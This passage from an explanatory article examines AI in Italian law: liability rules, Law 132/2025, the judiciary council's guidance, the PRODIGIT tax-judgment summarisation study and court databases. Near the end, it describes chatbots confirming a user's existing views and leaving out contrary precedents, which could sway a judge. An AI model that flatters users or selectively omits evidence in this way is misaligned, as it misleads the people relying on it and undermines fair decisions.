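Sartor and Giuseppe Contissa, a fellow legal scholar at Bologna who also signed the 2023 appeal, have studied how automation redistributes liability, notably in air traffic control. Their work does not represent AIxIA's position. In the hospital case, if the software finds more tumours than most radiologists do, trusting it may be reasonable, and a radiologist who wrongly overrules it may look careless. Responsibility then shifts towards the hospital and the maker. But if the hospital keeps the radiologist to catch the software's mistakes, failing to catch one may still count as fault.

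The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes claims against the maker easier. It expressly covers AI software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for Italy to write it into national law, according to Agent Liability's *Italy AI regulation*. Older products remain under the previous rules. Once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The maker can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

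The directive also covers component makers. If the hospital's software missed the tumour because of a defect in the general-purpose model it runs on, the patient may also be able to claim against the model's developer. Compensation would then follow the principle that AIxIA and its co-signatories defended for regulation, that responsibility should extend to the developer of the model.

The directive covers only makers and others in the supply chain, so it does not help with claims against the hospital or the radiologist. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims for fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

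Law 132/2025 gives Italy a way to fill part of this gap. Article 24 empowers the government to issue decrees that protect victims in civil cases, including through special rules on who has to prove what. The decrees must take account of the AI Act's risk categories. Such a decree could, for example, require a hospital that uses a high-risk system to prove that its staff had supervised it properly. GLACIS (2026), a compliance company, gives October 2026 as the deadline for the law's implementing decrees.

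## AI in Italian courts, up to 2026

Under Article 15 of Law 132/2025, only the judge may interpret and apply the law, assess the facts and evidence, and issue a ruling. AI may support this work in all courts, including the tax courts, according to *Taxpayer Rights* from the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Article 15 also puts the justice ministry in charge of AI for organising court services, simplifying judicial work and handling related administration.

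The Consiglio Superiore della Magistratura (CSM), the council that governs Italy's judges and prosecutors and protects their independence, has no comparable role. In September 2025 it objected that such tools can affect how judges do their work, and that the ministry should not introduce them on its own.

### The rules for four common tasks

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a court research or interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a particular case. The developer must manage risks, document the system and make human oversight possible, and the public body using it must assess its effect on fundamental rights. Administrative tools that don't affect individual cases are exempt from these duties. The Act's examples include tools for anonymising judgments, internal communication and allocating resources.

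The Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties, so judges currently get more practical guidance from the recommendations the CSM adopted on 8 October 2025. These allow AI for searching legal scholarship, writing abstracts for archives, organising work, revising language and translating. Monica Palmirani explains in *L'IA nella giustizia* that they are more cautious about case law. The CSM accepts AI that builds a search query or sorts the results by topic. It sees a greater risk in a system that picks the "most relevant" judgments, suggests the prevailing interpretation or generates reasoning from recurring patterns.

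| Task | AI Act | CSM and Italian law |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymising a judgment | Exempt | Software may hide names, but a court decides whether to hide them |
| Summarising a judgment | Exempt for filing; doubtful if the summary guides a judge's research | The CSM allows abstracts for archives |
| Predicting an outcome | High-risk if a court uses the forecast in a particular case | The CSM warns against making AI output the main basis for a decision |
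| Drafting a decision | Exempt for correcting language; high-risk for proposing the legal reasoning | The CSM allows language revision; the judge must decide |

Of these four tasks, the Act names only anonymisation. Whether the others count as high-risk depends on the tool's purpose, and one tool may have several. A summary is harmless when it helps a clerk file a judgment, but if it omits an exception, a judge who relies on summaries to find precedents may miss a relevant ruling. Contini therefore places summaries and semantic search in a grey area between administration and judging. A law firm's use of AI to forecast its own chances falls outside this high-risk category, which covers courts and alternative dispute resolution.

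The ministry also lets judges use Copilot, Microsoft's generative AI assistant. Judges received it in spring 2025 as part of their office software, without clear limits or general training, although the AI Act had required staff training since February. Since 1 January 2026 the ministry has presented it as a voluntary trial, and judges can ask to have it switched off. Contini expects Copilot to protect confidential data better than free chatbots that train on what users type. However, it can draw on emails and stored files, so careless access settings could bring secret material into an answer. Palmirani adds that the ministry would take on the duties of a developer if it adapted a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use.

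### PRODIGIT and the tax courts

The finance ministry, which is responsible for the tax courts' database, has tested automatic summaries on a large scale in the PRODIGIT project. It ran the project with the tax judges' governing council and €8 million of EU funding, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. PRODIGIT is not an AIxIA project, but Sartor, who is listed as a member of AIxIA's Argumentation Group, was one of the seven researchers who wrote up the work on summaries.

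Fidelangeli, Galli and colleagues (2025), in *The Summarization of Italian Tax-Law Decisions*, report that the best summaries came from generating each component separately and then combining them. Pisano, Fidelangeli and colleagues (2024), in *La sommarizzazione delle sentenze tributarie di merito nel progetto PRODIGIT*, explain that the few tax judgments available in digital form gained influence regardless of their merits. Courts in different regions also gave different answers to the same legal question. A complete database would make these differences visible but contain far more than anyone could read.

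The Court of Cassation publishes *massime*, short statements of legal principle written by its own magistrates, but only for its most important rulings. PRODIGIT aimed to summarise every tax judgment so that readers could decide which to read in full.

The team chose judgments on registration tax, which people pay when they register documents such as property sales. These judgments are fairly short and rarely involve other taxes. This made the task easier, so the results may not hold for long judgments about several taxes. The data consisted of 712 appeal judgments on disputed topics, 1,000 first-instance judgments and 1,260 appeal judgments from 2023. Software masked personal details, and a team checked samples.

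"Extractive" methods copy the most important sentences. Five older programs did this using measures such as word frequency, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did it from a prompt. "Abstractive" methods write a new text, and for these the team compared the two GPT models with two versions of IT5, a model family trained specifically for Italian.

It then tried three ways of prompting GPT-4. The first asked for a free-form summary, and the second asked for the legal questions in the judgment and the principle that answered each. The third, a combined method, used separate prompts for the court, the parties' requests, the first-instance result, the facts, the decision and the legal principles, then asked the model to merge the answers into one text.

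| Evaluators | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About a dozen experts | 11 methods, on three judgments each | Extracts left out important points; IT5 did badly; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote very good new summaries |
| Judges, lawyers and other experts (the article gives both 43 and about 80) | IT5 and two GPT-4 methods, on five judgments each | GPT-4's question-based summaries were the most complete and correct |
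| Ten tax-law experts | GPT-4's combined summaries | About 2.7 out of 3 on average |
| 40 young tax scholars and tax judges | 1,524 combined summaries | Most corrections concerned wording |

In the first two rounds, the evaluators did not know which method had produced which summary. They found that GPT-4's free summaries often left out important legal principles or were too brief. The question-based summaries were more precise but unlike the summaries lawyers usually read. The combined method was meant to correct both faults.

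On the three-point scale, 1 meant that a summary should be rejected and 3 that it could be published unchanged. An average of 2.7 is good, but it measures satisfaction rather than how often a summary contains a serious error.

A Sicilian father of two claimed the reduced tax rate for a first home, 2% instead of 9%, although he already owned a damp, mouldy flat with 17.9 square metres of usable space. The court allowed the claim because the flat was unsuitable for his family. The combined summary gives the right result, but according to its last paragraph, an expert report showed the flat to be *suitable*. This may be a typing error, like several others in the printed example, but it could mislead a judge looking for precedents on unsuitable homes.

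The team also used the summaries to improve searches. A program turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists, and ranked judgments by their closeness to the user's question. Comparing the question with each of a summary's four paragraphs worked as well as or better than comparing it with the full judgment, but only a few experts, all from the project, tried this.

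*Legal Summarisation through LLMs* (2023) set out a plan to publish the registration-tax summaries first and extend them to other taxes if the public responded well. PRODIGIT's database of judgments is now online. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that new judgments can take up to two months to appear, and that the ministry's IT company, Sogei, is working on easier access. The OECD lists the project as active. It is unclear whether the public database shows the AI summaries. The researchers' models are now several generations old, so current ones could probably do better.

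### What the ordinary courts have built or bought

The ordinary courts have received more money but have few working tools. Contini's survey covers a €50 million programme in which six university consortia worked with courts to reduce backlogs, partly through AI. They experimented with assigning cases, scheduling hearings and estimating workloads. One consortium developed Cicero, a writing assistant trained on more than 37,000 civil judgments. When Contini checked, only one prototype from the programme worked online, and it searched a collection of seven judgments.

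The ministry's own digitisation and data projects received €169 million from the EU's recovery fund. Their main product is the Banca Dati di Merito, a public database of about 10 million first-instance and appeal decisions. It uses Microsoft's Azure OpenAI services, and a system called Iride AI removes names. Court officials have also written about 3,500 abstracts, which judges approve, but these come from only three districts.

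The database replaced an older archive in December 2023, and lawyers lost access to the full texts. Software hid the parties' identities in every judgment and also removed dates and references to other rulings, which made many judgments hard to follow. In April 2025 an administrative court in Lazio ruled this blanket anonymisation unlawful, because the law allows names to be hidden only in specified cases or when a court grants a party's request. The court also found it inconsistent that private publishers could get the full texts.

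The ministry then let the claimants download full judgments, but the public version still hides the same information. Contini also reports that Civinini criticised the ruling, arguing that a ministry database is a further use of personal data and must comply with data protection law. On that view, hiding names can be justified if the criteria are public. Anonymisation has caused the fiercest dispute of the four tasks, although it is the only one that the AI Act expressly treats as low-risk.

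The ministry's other large project, the Data Lake, brings together court files and statistics for analysis. It began operating for civil justice in December 2025. The ministry planned to release six systems by June 2026, including one to identify the relationship between victims and offenders. The ministry has not made clear whether the Data Lake will only produce statistics or will also help judges research cases, or whether the CSM will be able to examine how it works.

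The ministry's January 2026 report mentions Copilot only in connection with staff training. It lists 24 AI initiatives from the university programme without stating whether the ministry will use them. Contini relied on public documents, so the survey could have missed a tool that a court uses but has not announced. The survey does not mention AIxIA as a developer or adviser.

### Predictive justice

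According to Contini, the only "predictive justice" service online in Italy does not use AI. For this service, judges and university researchers in Brescia study the local courts' employment judgments and publish the prevailing approaches. A worker's lawyer can then see how the courts usually treat a similar claim.

Supporters of AI want to do this for far more cases. In 2021 the justice ministry's IT department hoped that AI would give judges a full picture of the case law, keep them from accidentally contradicting one another and reveal their unconscious biases. Pisano and colleagues have the more modest aim of letting a tax judge check whether there is an established line of decisions, while people still make the choices. This could also save time, since a lawyer who knows that a claim nearly always fails may advise against bringing it.

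The PRODIGIT experiments tested summaries and searches, not forecasts. In separate work, Galli, Grundler and colleagues, including Sartor and Torroni, tried to predict from the text of 226 VAT judgments whether the court had upheld or rejected a request. But judges write these texts knowing the result, so their account of the facts may point towards it. Forecasting a pending case from the parties' documents would be a harder and more useful test.

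Palmirani, a professor of legal informatics at Bologna and president of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, worries more that AI will change the conditions in which judges decide than that it will replace them. Chatbots tend to confirm what the user already thinks and can produce more arguments than anyone can check. Software that groups similar judgments may also hide an original one.

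Suppose a judge is inclined to refuse the Sicilian father's claim and asks a chatbot for precedents. The chatbot returns ten refusals but omits the ruling that a home must be large enough for the family. The judge writes the decision personally and believes the conclusion is independent. Article 15 offers little protection, because the judge made the decision.

The evidence for this kind of influence is indirect. Palmirani cites a study in *Science* in which the most persuasive chatbots presented more than 25 pieces of information in ten minutes, but that experiment concerned political opinions. Judges have legal training, hear both sides and must give reasons that a higher court can review, so they may be harder to persuade. But a judge with a heavy caseload has little time to check 25 claims. Existing databases and *massime* also influence judges by making some rulings easier to find, although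 a judge can usually see who selected the rulings and on what grounds.

One of Palmirani's suggestions is to add a "devil's advocate", an AI agent that challenges the user's first hypothesis. In the example, it would search for judgments in the father's favour. This would be fairly easy to try, but an agent built on the same model might miss the same ruling.

### Hybrid AI and its cost

More broadly, Palmirani proposes hybrid AI, which combines language models with explicit legal rules and structured legal texts. A language model could extract the facts from the parties' documents. A database using Akoma Ntoso, a standard format for marking up legal documents, could supply the version of the law in force on the relevant date. Defeasible rules could then derive a conclusion and show each step. This would address the tendency Palmirani sees in language models to confuse current provisions with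 repealed ones.

In the Sicilian case, such a system could find the right version of the tax relief and establish that the father already owned a flat. It could not decide whether 17.9 square metres was suitable for a family of three unless someone had written a minimum size into the rules. A fixed minimum would make the answer predictable, but the program would then ignore the damp and mould. Palmirani warns against turning flexible legal principles into fixed code. The system would have to leave suitability, the only real issue in the case, to the judge.

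Hybrid AI is therefore most useful for rules with clear conditions, such as deadlines, fees and tax rates. Even for these, people have to repeat the slow work of writing and checking the rules after every reform.

Palmirani cites no trial of hybrid AI in a court. The argument for using it is based partly on the limits of language models, two of which scored 79% and 73% on tests of American and Canadian law. Newer models have since surpassed one of the two, GPT-5.1. Palmirani knows of no comparable test for Italian law, and AMELIA covers only the labelling of arguments.

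Contini's survey includes two partial attempts. Researchers in Pavia and Milan built a drafting tool that combined logical rules with machine learning, and the Bologna prototype with seven judgments used Akoma Ntoso. Neither became usable in courts' daily work. A better test would be to run a current language model on the same Italian cases with and without the added rules, then compare the errors avoided with the hours spent writing and checking the rules.
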